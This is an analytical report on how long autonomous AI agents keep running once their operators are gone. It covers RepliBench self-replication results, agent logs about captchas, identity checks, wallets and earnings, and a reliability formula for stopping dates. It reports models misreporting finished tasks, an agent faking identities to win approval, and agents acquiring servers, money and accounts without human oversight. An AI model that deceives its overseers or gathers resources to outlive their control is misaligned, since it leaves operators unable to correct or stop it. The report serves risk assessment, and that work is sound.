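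Models did best on tasks with a clear interface. They could navigate a hosting company's website, choose a suitably sized server and send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But none passed the identity check, and the researchers concluded that agents would struggle to use ordinary financial services without a person's help. The researchers expected later models to do much better on the identity check, because image generators had improved since the tests.

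The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 7 per cent chance on each attempt would score about 52 per cent. Outside the test, a company that has seen nine failed sign-ups from the same server may well block the tenth.

Published descriptions of the benchmark give different numbers of tasks and models. The AI Security Institute's blog post gives 65 tasks and seven models in its text, but 86 tasks in a caption. The abstract of the research paper, also called *RepliBench*, gives 86 tasks and five models. The figure of 65 tasks may come from an earlier draft. The blog post's chart shows only the five strongest models, which probably explains the different model counts. The headline scores are the same in both, so the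 discrepancies don't affect the findings.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives later scores for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. An agent leaving an unpaid server may therefore find it easier to rent another than to get itself running there.

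The later scores don't show whether any model had learned to pass the identity check, because the published averages combine many tasks. The AI Security Institute warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world. Newer models would probably score higher, but the tasks would still be simplified.

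There is less evidence from 2026 on this question. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, but persuading people in a test is different from satisfying a bank or hosting company.

### Tenner's attempt to turn $4.75 into $10

Public trials use real websites, but nobody controls the conditions or checks the results. On 2 September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published emails from two agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first called itself Tenner and said it was a Claude model with a rented server, a limited budget for model use and a wallet holding $4.75. It had 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity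 checks or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

Those rules put Tenner in much the same position as an agent that has lost its operator and won't impersonate them. Tenner's one large advantage was that somebody had already supplied the server and the model.

Tenner reported that no identity check stopped it in twenty hours, because it never got far enough to meet one. It listed five other obstacles:

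| Obstacle | Where Tenner met it | Would more time or a bigger server help? |
|---|---|---|
| Captchas | Four servers of the social network Mastodon, most of those it tried on the forum network Lemmy, Substack and two DNS services | No |
| Distrust of data-centre connections | GitHub refused it; Hacker News let it register but hid its posts | No |
| Age of the account | The forum lemmy.world deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old | Yes, after a week |
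| Slow payouts | Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr | Yes, but identity checks are likely to follow |
| Too little memory | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser | Yes |

The 24-hour deadline and the small server account for part of this list. An agent with six months of credit could wait a week for an account to mature, or two days for a payout. It would then face the identity checks that Tenner never reached, so their absence from Tenner's list is only weak evidence that they matter less.

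### How far to trust the logs

When a commenter asked whether a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier replied "Possibly", and added that both emails read like AI writing. Most other public logs also leave a person's role in doubt. The agent usually writes the log, its human may have helped more than the log shows, and several authors have something to sell.

Some logs contain plain mistakes. *168 Cycles Blocked*, by an agent that had run for about 33 days, reports that missing credentials blocked 9 of its 41 goals, or 22 per cent, but later gives the blocked share as 78 per cent. Reports of specific refusals are easier to believe than the general lessons the agents draw from them, especially when several logs describe the same refusal at the same website.

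An agent may also give up on a check that it could have passed. In *My AI Agent Can't Sign Up for GitHub*, Kuro says it can't tell which of several cups holds the most liquid, a question in GitHub's captcha. But it also says it didn't try and immediately asked its human to solve the puzzles. Similarly, the AI Security Institute found that some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

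The models may therefore be able to do more than the logs show. The difference between inability and refusal matters less for predicting what will happen to a particular agent, because a dependency that the agent doesn't replace will lapse either way. It matters if the operator plans to change the model or the instructions. A new model might attempt a check that the old one declined, including one it has no right to pass.

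### Code hosts, publishing sites and social networks

In several logs, agents can work on GitHub but can't easily create an account. GitHub rejected Tenner's connection from a data centre. Field Notes Studio, a business that describes itself as run entirely by AI agents, reports in *The Signup Wall* that picture puzzles stopped it at both GitHub and its competitor GitLab. Kuro filled in GitHub's signup form until it reached ten rounds of puzzles, which its human solved in about a minute. Kuro then used the account for its daily work.

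The studio also failed to sign up for Neocities, a free web host, which used another puzzle that the studio's tools couldn't solve. Codeberg, another code host, rejected the studio's email address because the domain was on a list of disposable ones. Somebody evidently resolved that problem later, because the studio published its post on Codeberg's web hosting.

Tenner ruled out the freelance marketplaces Upwork and Fiverr because they paid too slowly for its deadline. *168 Cycles Blocked* reports that an automated check rejected its agent's browser at both sites. Neither agent did a job there, so these trials don't show whether clients would have paid for the work.

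The same agent had three articles ready for Dev.to, a site for programmers. The site accepts articles through an API but requires people to create accounts in a browser. Without an account, the agent couldn't publish the articles or join discussions there as it had planned. It had also written six chapters of a memoir for Substack but couldn't post them without a login from a human's browser. It published on GitHub Pages instead, where it already had access.

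An agent that opens a social account may still find that nobody sees its posts. Tenner registered on Hacker News and lemmy.world, but one site hid its posts and the other deleted a post. Kuro posted twice on X through a browser before X flagged the account.

Some websites now set traps for language models in their sign-up forms. The second agent to email Schneier surveyed 497 Lemmy servers. Of the 477 that responded, 257 required a written application, and eight of those included an instruction meant to expose a bot. Those eight servers had 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or about 13 per cent, because one of them was the largest server. The agent didn't apply to any of the eight, explaining that the forms existed to catch bots that answered as though they were human applicants.

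### Email addresses and phone numbers

An agent can obtain an email address without its operator, although other services may not accept it. Tenner set up its own mail server and address without buying a domain or giving a card or phone number. Six of its first seven messages got through, but a smaller mail host refused the seventh because the server lacked a DNS record that only the owner of its network address could create.

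The second agent did worse because its own server couldn't deliver to most mail providers, so it emailed Schneier through another company. Seven messages are too few to show which experience is typical, but both agents depended on the company that supplied their server's network address. After an agent moves to a new host, recipients could reject its messages even if it kept its mail program and files.

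Agents use an email address to register for other services as well as to receive mail. Codeberg turned away Field Notes Studio because of its email domain, and when the studio tried to open a mailbox at mail.com, a more established provider, the captcha never finished loading. The agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues did get ProtonMail accounts, but with considerable human help. An abandoned agent may therefore be able to answer its customers from a new address but not register anywhere else with it.

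The logs contain no case of an agent obtaining a phone number that other services would accept. Several of the other obstacles the studio faced also involved text-message checks, which it left to a person. A helper can receive a code on their own phone, but the new account then depends on the helper's number, which the agent could also lose access to later.

### Servers, models and domain names

The public trials provide little evidence about whether agents can obtain servers and models, because people supplied both before the agents began. The strong results on renting servers come from simulations. Conway's service for agents with wallets is the most likely real-world example, but most of the evidence for it comes from Conway.

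The trials show that agents can run existing accounts for a long time. The agent behind *The infrastructure wall* can deploy programs on Cloudflare, edit DNS records, and send and receive email with keys that its human, Håkon, obtained for it. It asks him whenever it needs a new domain or mailbox. It also built a service meant to supply other agents with email, DNS and web hosting, but Håkon had to register the domain, and none of the three functions worked at the time of the post.

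That agent was unable to register a domain, partly because of the registrar it used. Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe now lets an agent register one using a human's login, though this is less useful when the operator has died than when they are only busy.

*168 Cycles Blocked* gives the clearest count of what an agent can do with the access it already has. The agent completed 27 of its 41 goals, all without needing a new credential. Two of the credentials it lacked were for its own mailbox and database, and it lacked them only because its operator hadn't put them on the server. Gaps like this are worth checking for first when reviewing an agent, since the operator can fill them in minutes.

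Field Notes Studio estimates that a person needs about two minutes to complete each sign-up, and that agents can then use the account alone. It recommends that operators spend an afternoon creating every account an agent will need. An operator planning an absence could include accounts with a second server host and a second model provider. These accounts would still be in the operator's name, so they would protect the agent better against a supplier's failure than against the operator's death.

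### Wallets and payout accounts

Creating a wallet was the easiest replacement in any of the trials. Tenner generated a new key, and a marketplace that offers paid tasks to AI agents accepted it thirty seconds later without an identity check. Getting money was harder. Tenner found that the rewards advertised on the marketplace were about twice the money set aside to pay them. The only task that could pay out before its deadline required a stake of $13.27 to compete for $10.50, and Tenner had $4.75.

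Software for moving money is also becoming easier to connect to an agent. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that link AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let an agent make transfers or trades instead of only reading data. The Institute relied on the tools' descriptions and didn't check whether the tools worked.

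The best documented case involving ordinary money is sai-builder's *I Let an AI Agent Set Up My Payout Account*, in which an agent entered bank details on a platform that sells digital products. The agent looked up the bank and branch codes, wrote the account holder's name in several scripts, corrected entries that the form rejected and saved the result. It worked in a browser where its human had already logged in.

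The human had to supply the account number, date of birth and home address. sai-builder argues that proof of identity is the other thing an agent can't provide, but doesn't say the platform asked for it during the trial. The form was complete without it, so the check would presumably come later.

At the translation company, the agent may have the founder's date of birth and bank details in its files. If so, it could fill in such a form after her death, but the payments would go to her estate, so the agent could not spend them.

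### What agents earned

Few of the agents in these logs come close to covering their costs. The agent that wrote *What $15 a day buys you* had run for 58 days on a budget of $15 a day for model calls and had earned $50, all from one project. If it used its whole budget, it spent $870 and earned about 6 cents per dollar.

In *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally set itself a target of $10,000 in 60 days, using accounts that a human had opened and a prepaid card with $100 on it. Its main product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needed 257 sales. After two days it had 24 visitors and no sales. That is far too early to judge the business, but Tally had also found another AI selling similar guides that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

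Tally recorded no spending in those two days, so its log evidently leaves out the cost of the model it runs on. Such logs often omit this cost. If a human pays for the model or server separately, an agent can appear to break even while depending entirely on that human.

Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which several agents share a wallet and stop when it is empty. They began with the equivalent of €100 and a budget of €1.50 a day. By 2 May 2026, two agents remained, with a budget of €1 a day, and the wallet held about $114 plus a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. The wallet is public, so anyone can check the balance, but they can't tell from the balance alone whether the money came from customers or from a friend.

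Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base records rising AI agent commerce with 43M in activity* reports that an agent called Felix has taken in more than $261,395 from products it runs. The figure is self-reported and doesn't subtract costs. The article got it through Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase created and that benefits from such stories. If accurate, the figure would show that an agent can sell things, but not that Felix could keep its payment accounts without the people behind it.

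Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts 18.3 million payments on five blockchains in August over x402, a system for paying per request. A single service for moving money between blockchains accounts for 88 per cent of the value. Bitquery attributes about 71 per cent of the payments to agents making tiny purchases on Base and Polygon, and puts the total value of these purchases at about $57,000. The true total must be higher, because 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon alone come to $57,000. Two repeating streams, one on Base and one on Polygon, make up 83 per cent of the agent payments Bitquery found.

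The median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, according to the blockchain data company Bitquery, and two in five received less than a dollar. Fewer than 6 per cent of the sellers active in July received anything in August. Bitquery can't tell whether an AI controls a particular wallet, but its figures are still a useful guide to what an agent might earn on Base.

An agent that costs $75 a month would need thirty times the median seller's income to cover its costs. At Base's median price of 0.6 cents, it would have to make 12,500 sales a month. Only 95 of more than 80,000 sellers made at least 1,000 sales in July. Nearly all of those 95 were still trading in August, so a steady business is possible but rare. An agent could also charge more if it offered something buyers couldn't get for a fraction of a cent.

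Even these small incomes depend on a subsidy. The companies that submit the payments to the blockchain usually cover the network fee. If they passed it on to sellers, a seller on Base charging the median price would lose about a fifth of its income.

### Which dependencies an agent can replace

The ratings below cover what agents have done outside simulations. "Now" means an agent can get a working replacement without anyone's help. "With help" means a person has to complete at least one step, and often becomes the new account holder. "Not shown" means no trial includes a successful case.

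| Dependency | Replaceable? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Now | Tenner made one in seconds; a new wallet starts empty |
| TLS certificate | Now | Free issuers automate it, if the agent still controls the domain |
| Email address | Now, with limits | Six of Tenner's seven messages arrived; some websites reject unfamiliar addresses |
| Server | With help | Models can rent one in simulations; Conway offers servers to agents with wallets, but no log records a purchase |
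| Access to a model | With help | People supplied it in the trials; Conway also sells it |
| Domain name | With help | Håkon registered one for his agent; Cloudflare's arrangement needs a human's login |
| Code-hosting account | With help | Kuro's human solved the captcha in about a minute |
| Social-media account | With help | Tenner opened two accounts alone, but the sites hid or deleted its posts |
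| Bank or payout account | With help | An agent can complete the form; a person must supply private details and prove who they are |
| Phone number | Not shown | Helpers receive codes on their own phones |
| Followers and reputation | Not shown | New accounts start without them, and some sites restrict new members |
| Income that covers costs | Not shown | Most logs report little or nothing; Felix's revenue is self-reported and its costs are unknown |

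## Estimating when a particular agent stops

An agent keeps running after it loses a dependency if it has a substitute. Losing one of two model accounts makes little difference to an agent that can switch between them, but losing its only server stops it at once. An estimate therefore needs the date each dependency will lapse and a list of what the agent could use instead.

### The procedure and the formula

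The estimate takes four steps:

1. List the functions the agent can't do without. Most agents need somewhere to run, a model to call and a way to reach the people they serve.
2. List the alternatives for each function. An alternative counts only if the agent or its program can switch to it without the operator.
3. List what each alternative depends on, and date each dependency's lapse on the assumption that nobody attends to it. Include a grace period only if the service stays on during it.
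4. Find the first function with no working alternative left. The agent stops on that date.

If L(d) is the lapse date of a dependency d, the stopping date T is:

T = min over functions [ max over alternatives [ min over dependencies L(d) ] ]

An alternative fails as soon as one of its dependencies lapses, so the innermost term takes the earliest date. A function continues while at least one of its alternatives works, so the middle term takes the latest date. The agent needs all its functions, so the outer term takes the earliest date again.

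Suppose an agent has two servers. The first needs both a login that works until day 200 and a payment card that fails on day 40, so it shuts down on day 40. The second is prepaid until day 70, so the agent has a server until then. But the agent also needs a model, and its only model account ends on day 60, so it stops that day.

The formula comes from reliability theory, which engineers use to predict when a system of many parts will fail. *Predicting failure times of coherent systems* (Navarro, Arriaza and Suárez-Llorens, 2024) uses an equivalent version based on path sets, groups of components that can keep the system working by themselves. For an agent, a path set is one complete choice of server, model and domain. Each choice lasts until one of its parts fails, and the agent stops when no working choice is left. Grouping the dependencies by function gives the same date and also shows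 which function failed.

The formula compares dates, so a reserve's end date must be counted from the day the agent starts using it. If one model account has 90 days of credit and a second has 60, an agent that uses up the first before starting the second can call a model until day 150.

### An invented agent whose operator dies

In a hypothetical example, an agent researches a daily briefing and emails it to subscribers from its own domain. It has $900 of prepaid model credit and uses $10 a day. The model account does not top up automatically. The agent's server costs $40 a month, charged to the operator's card, and its domain registration expires in 150 days.

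The operator dies on day 0. The bank blocks the card on day 20, so the server payment fails on day 30. The host leaves the server running for an assumed 14-day grace period, which ends on day 44.

| Function | Only alternative | Function ends |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a model | Prepaid credit | Day 90 |
| Running the program | Server paid by card | Day 44 |
| Reaching subscribers | The domain | Day 150 |

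The agent stops on day 44, with $460 of model credit left. That money can't save it, because the host doesn't accept model credit.

The agent's stopping date shifts in jumps, depending on when the bank learns of the death. If the bank blocked the card on day 31, the invoice on day 30 would go through, the next one would fail on day 60, and the agent would last until day 74. If the bank never found out, the agent would stop on day 90, when the model credit ran out. A one-day delay in telling the bank can therefore keep the agent running for an extra month, and the most that any delay can add is 46 days.

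When dates are uncertain, engineers often use simulation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo for Reliability Theory* (2016) describes the traditional method, which draws a random lifetime for each component, works out when the system fails, and repeats this many times. The invented agent is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the bank blocks the card by day 30, a 30 per cent chance that it does so in the following 30 days, and a 20 per cent chance that it takes longer. The agent then has a 50 per cent chance of stopping on day 44, a 30 per cent chance of stopping on day 74 and a 20 per cent chance of stopping on day 90. These chances are more useful to report than the average stopping date, day 62, because the agent can't stop on that day.

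### Adding a $500 wallet

The agent could also have a wallet with $500 in a cryptocurrency that both the host and the model provider accept. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. The calculation shows how long the agent could run on this money, but the money may still belong to the operator's estate, in which case the agent may have no right to spend it.

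A single lapse date for the wallet would be misleading, because the date depends on what the wallet has to pay for. It has to be worked out payment by payment:

| Day | What happens | Wallet balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pays the server invoice | $460 |
| 60 | Pays the server invoice | $420 |
| 90 | Pays the server invoice; model credit runs out | $380 |
| 120 | Has spent $300 on the model; leaves the server invoice unpaid | $80 |
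| 128 | Spends the last of the money on the model | $0 |

The agent lasts until about day 128, nearly three times as long as without the wallet, and the domain still has 22 days left at that point. To last that long, the agent has to skip the invoice on day 120 and use the grace period, which would keep the server on until day 134. A script that paid every invoice on time would run out of money for the model on day 124.

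If the agent switched to a cheaper model on day 90 and cut its model costs to 50 cents a day, the wallet could cover both the model and the server until day 300. The briefing would then stop reaching subscribers on day 150, when the domain expired, unless the registrar also accepted payment from the wallet.

### When the operator loses interest

If the agent has no wallet and the operator is alive but no longer reads the briefing or any email about it, the card keeps paying until it expires on day 610, and the domain renews automatically.

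Without automatic top-up, the agent still stops on day 90. The card could easily pay for more credit, but nobody buys any.

Automatic top-up changes the result. Suppose the provider restores the balance to $400 whenever it falls to $100. The last successful top-up falls within the 30 days before the card expires, so the model credit runs out between days 620 and 650. The server invoice fails on day 630, and the grace period ends on day 644. The agent therefore stops between days 620 and 644, or later if an account updater gives the suppliers the new card details.

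Few operators are likely to ignore the bill for that long. The model and server together add about $340 a month to the card statement, which gives someone who no longer wants the briefing a good reason to cancel. An agent that cost $5 a month would be much more likely to run until the card expires.

### When the operator is a company being wound up

Suppose instead that the agent belongs to a small publishing company. A liquidator takes over on day 0 and stops the company's card on day 10. If the liquidator never notices the server, the invoice payment fails on day 30 and the agent stops on day 44, as it did after the individual operator's death.

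If the liquidator finds the server contract and cancels it on day 15, the agent stops that day with $750 of credit unused. An estimate based only on expiry dates would miss this. When somebody has the power and a reason to shut the agent down, the estimate also needs a date for that decision, and that date applies to every alternative the person controls.

If the server is billed to an employee's personal card, the charge won't appear in the company's accounts, and the agent could instead last until its model credit runs out on day 90.

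| What happens to the operator | What the agent has | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dies; card blocked on day 20 | No wallet | Day 44 |
| Dies; card blocked on day 20 | $500 wallet | About day 128 |
| Loses interest; card goes on paying | No automatic top-up | Day 90 |
| Loses interest; card goes on paying | Automatic top-up | Between days 620 and 644 |
| Company wound up; liquidator cancels the server | No wallet | Day 15 |
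| Company wound up; liquidator only stops the card | No wallet | Day 44 |

### Do abandoned agents stop at once or run on?

In all of these cases the agent keeps running past day 0 and then stops, usually within a few months. astral100's claim that an abandoned agent "just stops" is therefore wrong about the timing, and the identity-security writers' warning that such agents keep running applies mainly where somebody continues to pay. An operator's death and a company's winding-up can lead to the same stop date, because in both cases the card fails before the first invoice.

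These dates come from invented figures, so they can't show how often each outcome happens. The closest real test is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents for about twelve weeks on software built on OpenClaw. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and had to earn more before it ran out. None earned enough, and from 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any of them earned independently was $5, on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays. The invented agent costs $10 a day, so $5 would keep it running for half a day.

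The researchers were still around to create accounts and repair failures, so agents without an operator would probably have done worse. But the researchers also kept changing the software during the run, and later versions may earn more. For now, an estimate should count future income as zero unless the agent has a record of earning money.

Agents can also run unnoticed. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82 per cent of organisations had AI agents on their systems that they hadn't known about. But the survey doesn't show what happens after a company closes, because these organisations were still trading and paying their bills. An agent unknown to the organisation may also still have an owner somewhere within it.

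Hu and Fangting make the strongest case that agents can keep running without their owners, because they consider agents on a blockchain, where nothing signals that an owner has died. They cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to cover their costs. Some of those agents survived and others died out. They also expect that outsiders could restrict an ownerless agent, for example if a stablecoin issuer froze its funds. Outside services like this belong in the estimate, as any other dependency does.

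Their argument does point to a limit of the formula, which estimates only when the agent first stops. If its program and memory survive, someone can pay to restart it, perhaps years later. Estimating when the agent becomes unrecoverable is a separate task, which depends on when the last copy of its files disappears.

### Shared and circular dependencies

A backup helps less than it seems to if it shares a dependency with the original. Navarro and colleagues point out that many studies treat components as independent, although parts of one system usually share an environment or a load. If two servers each have a 20 per cent chance of lapsing this year, the chance of losing both is 4 per cent when the causes are unrelated, but 20 per cent when the only risk is that the card paying for both fails.

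Shared recovery channels are harder to spot because losing one often has no immediate effect. Two hosting accounts may send login codes to the same phone number, and the agent won't notice that the number has lapsed until it next needs to log in. VentraIP's *Why Your Registrant Email Shouldn't Match Your Domain* warns that the emails needed to authorise a domain transfer can also fail, so an heir may not be able to move the domain to another registrar.

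In a circular dependency, neither of two services can be recovered without the other. An example is the AWS account whose login email used a domain registered in the same account. According to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 domain registration*, AWS suspends domains registered in an account within five days of closing or suspending that account.

If the invented agent's server and domain were both at AWS and AWS suspended the account on day 44, the domain would stop working by day 49 instead of day 150. A spare server at another company would then keep the program running but couldn't send the briefing from its usual address.

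Even experts miss such links. When Facebook lost DNS during its October 2021 outage, many of the internal tools its engineers normally used to fix outages also broke, and engineers had to go to the data centres in person (Facebook, 2021).

### Early flags and changes of terms

A provider can flag an account on any day, so it is better to treat a flag as a continuing risk than as an event with a fixed date. If we assume a 2 per cent chance each week of a flag that only the operator could clear, the hypothetical agent has a 12 per cent chance of being cut off by day 44, 31 per cent by day 128 and 83 per cent by day 620. A card's expiry date is therefore a poor guide to when an agent that might run for years will stop.

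An agent's risk of being stopped depends on what it does. In the trial by Masumori and colleagues, a stranger emailed one agent an API key, and the agent used it in a command without checking whether the sender could be trusted. No serious harm followed, but using a stolen key could get an agent suspended even if all its bills are paid.

Prices and terms can also change without any action by the agent. The Next Web (2026) reports that from 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscription allowance to run OpenClaw. Customers had to pay separately, and some faced costs up to 50 times higher. Anthropic then announced a monthly credit for such use, but unused credit would not carry over to the next month, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*.

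Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the company paused the planned change on 15 June and that outside apps still drew on the subscription allowance. On 7 October, the company added monthly API credits to some plans. An estimate made in April for a subscription-based agent could have been out of date by June.

The effect of a price rise is easy to calculate in advance. If the model's price doubled on day 30, the invented agent's credit would run out on day 60, and its $500 wallet would run out on day 81 instead of day 128. Without the wallet, the agent would still stop on day 44, because the server would fail before the credit ran out.

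The daily cost also needs measuring. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who used OpenClaw heavily found that it would cost $25 to $50 a day at Anthropic's metered prices. At that rate, $900 would last 18 to 36 days, and the invented agent would lose its model before its server. The analyst then cut the cost about twentyfold by switching to a cheaper model.

### Agents that degrade before they stop

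An agent can become useless well before its program stops. Suppose an agent takes its instructions from the operator's Gmail account. If a relative resets the password on day 25 and this revokes the agent's access, the agent may keep running until day 44 without receiving any instructions. An estimate should give both the last day the agent can do its job and the last day it can run.

Some of this decline comes from the agent itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. It also noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so newer models may keep going for longer. Hu and Fangting describe a slower change, in which an agent without an owner to notice and correct mistakes can drift from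 its original purpose as its memory grows and its model changes.

An agent can also be short of money before its funds are gone. Early in the trial by Masumori and colleagues, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. An agent with no operator might have to notice the waste and change the setting itself.

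### Checking an estimate safely

Most errors are found by reviewing the actual accounts. The reviewer should check the record for each dependency against the provider's billing page, including the next renewal date and whether automatic renewal is on. If nobody knows which company manages the domain, ICANN's free lookup tool can identify the registrar. ICANN can't fix problems with a domain, so the owner has to contact the registrar or reseller (ICANN, 2023).

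Testing on the live agent is risky. A deliberately declined card could get the real account suspended, and a cancelled key may be impossible to restore. A copy of the agent on a separate machine is safer:

1. Remove every live credential from the copy, and give it test keys with a low spending limit.
2. Give it a separate mailbox, and block messages to real customers.
3. Send it the kind of notice that the host would send after a declined payment. Record whether the agent reads it, tells anyone or switches to an alternative.
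4. Cut off the model, the domain and the mailbox one at a time, and note what else stops working.
5. Restart the machine and check that the agent comes back without a person logging in.

Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* describes a sandbox where businesses can move a simulated clock forward to see what happens when an annual renewal payment fails. An operator could set up a test subscription there and pass the failure notices to the copy of the agent. This tests how the agent responds, but not how long a real host would wait before switching off the server. The reviewer needs the host's current terms to find that out.

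The estimate should be redone whenever a dependency fails. When the payment for the invented agent's server fails on day 30, it also shows that the same card can't renew the domain on day 150. Someone who notices on day 31 has 13 days to pay the host before the agent stops, and can replace the card at the registrar that afternoon.
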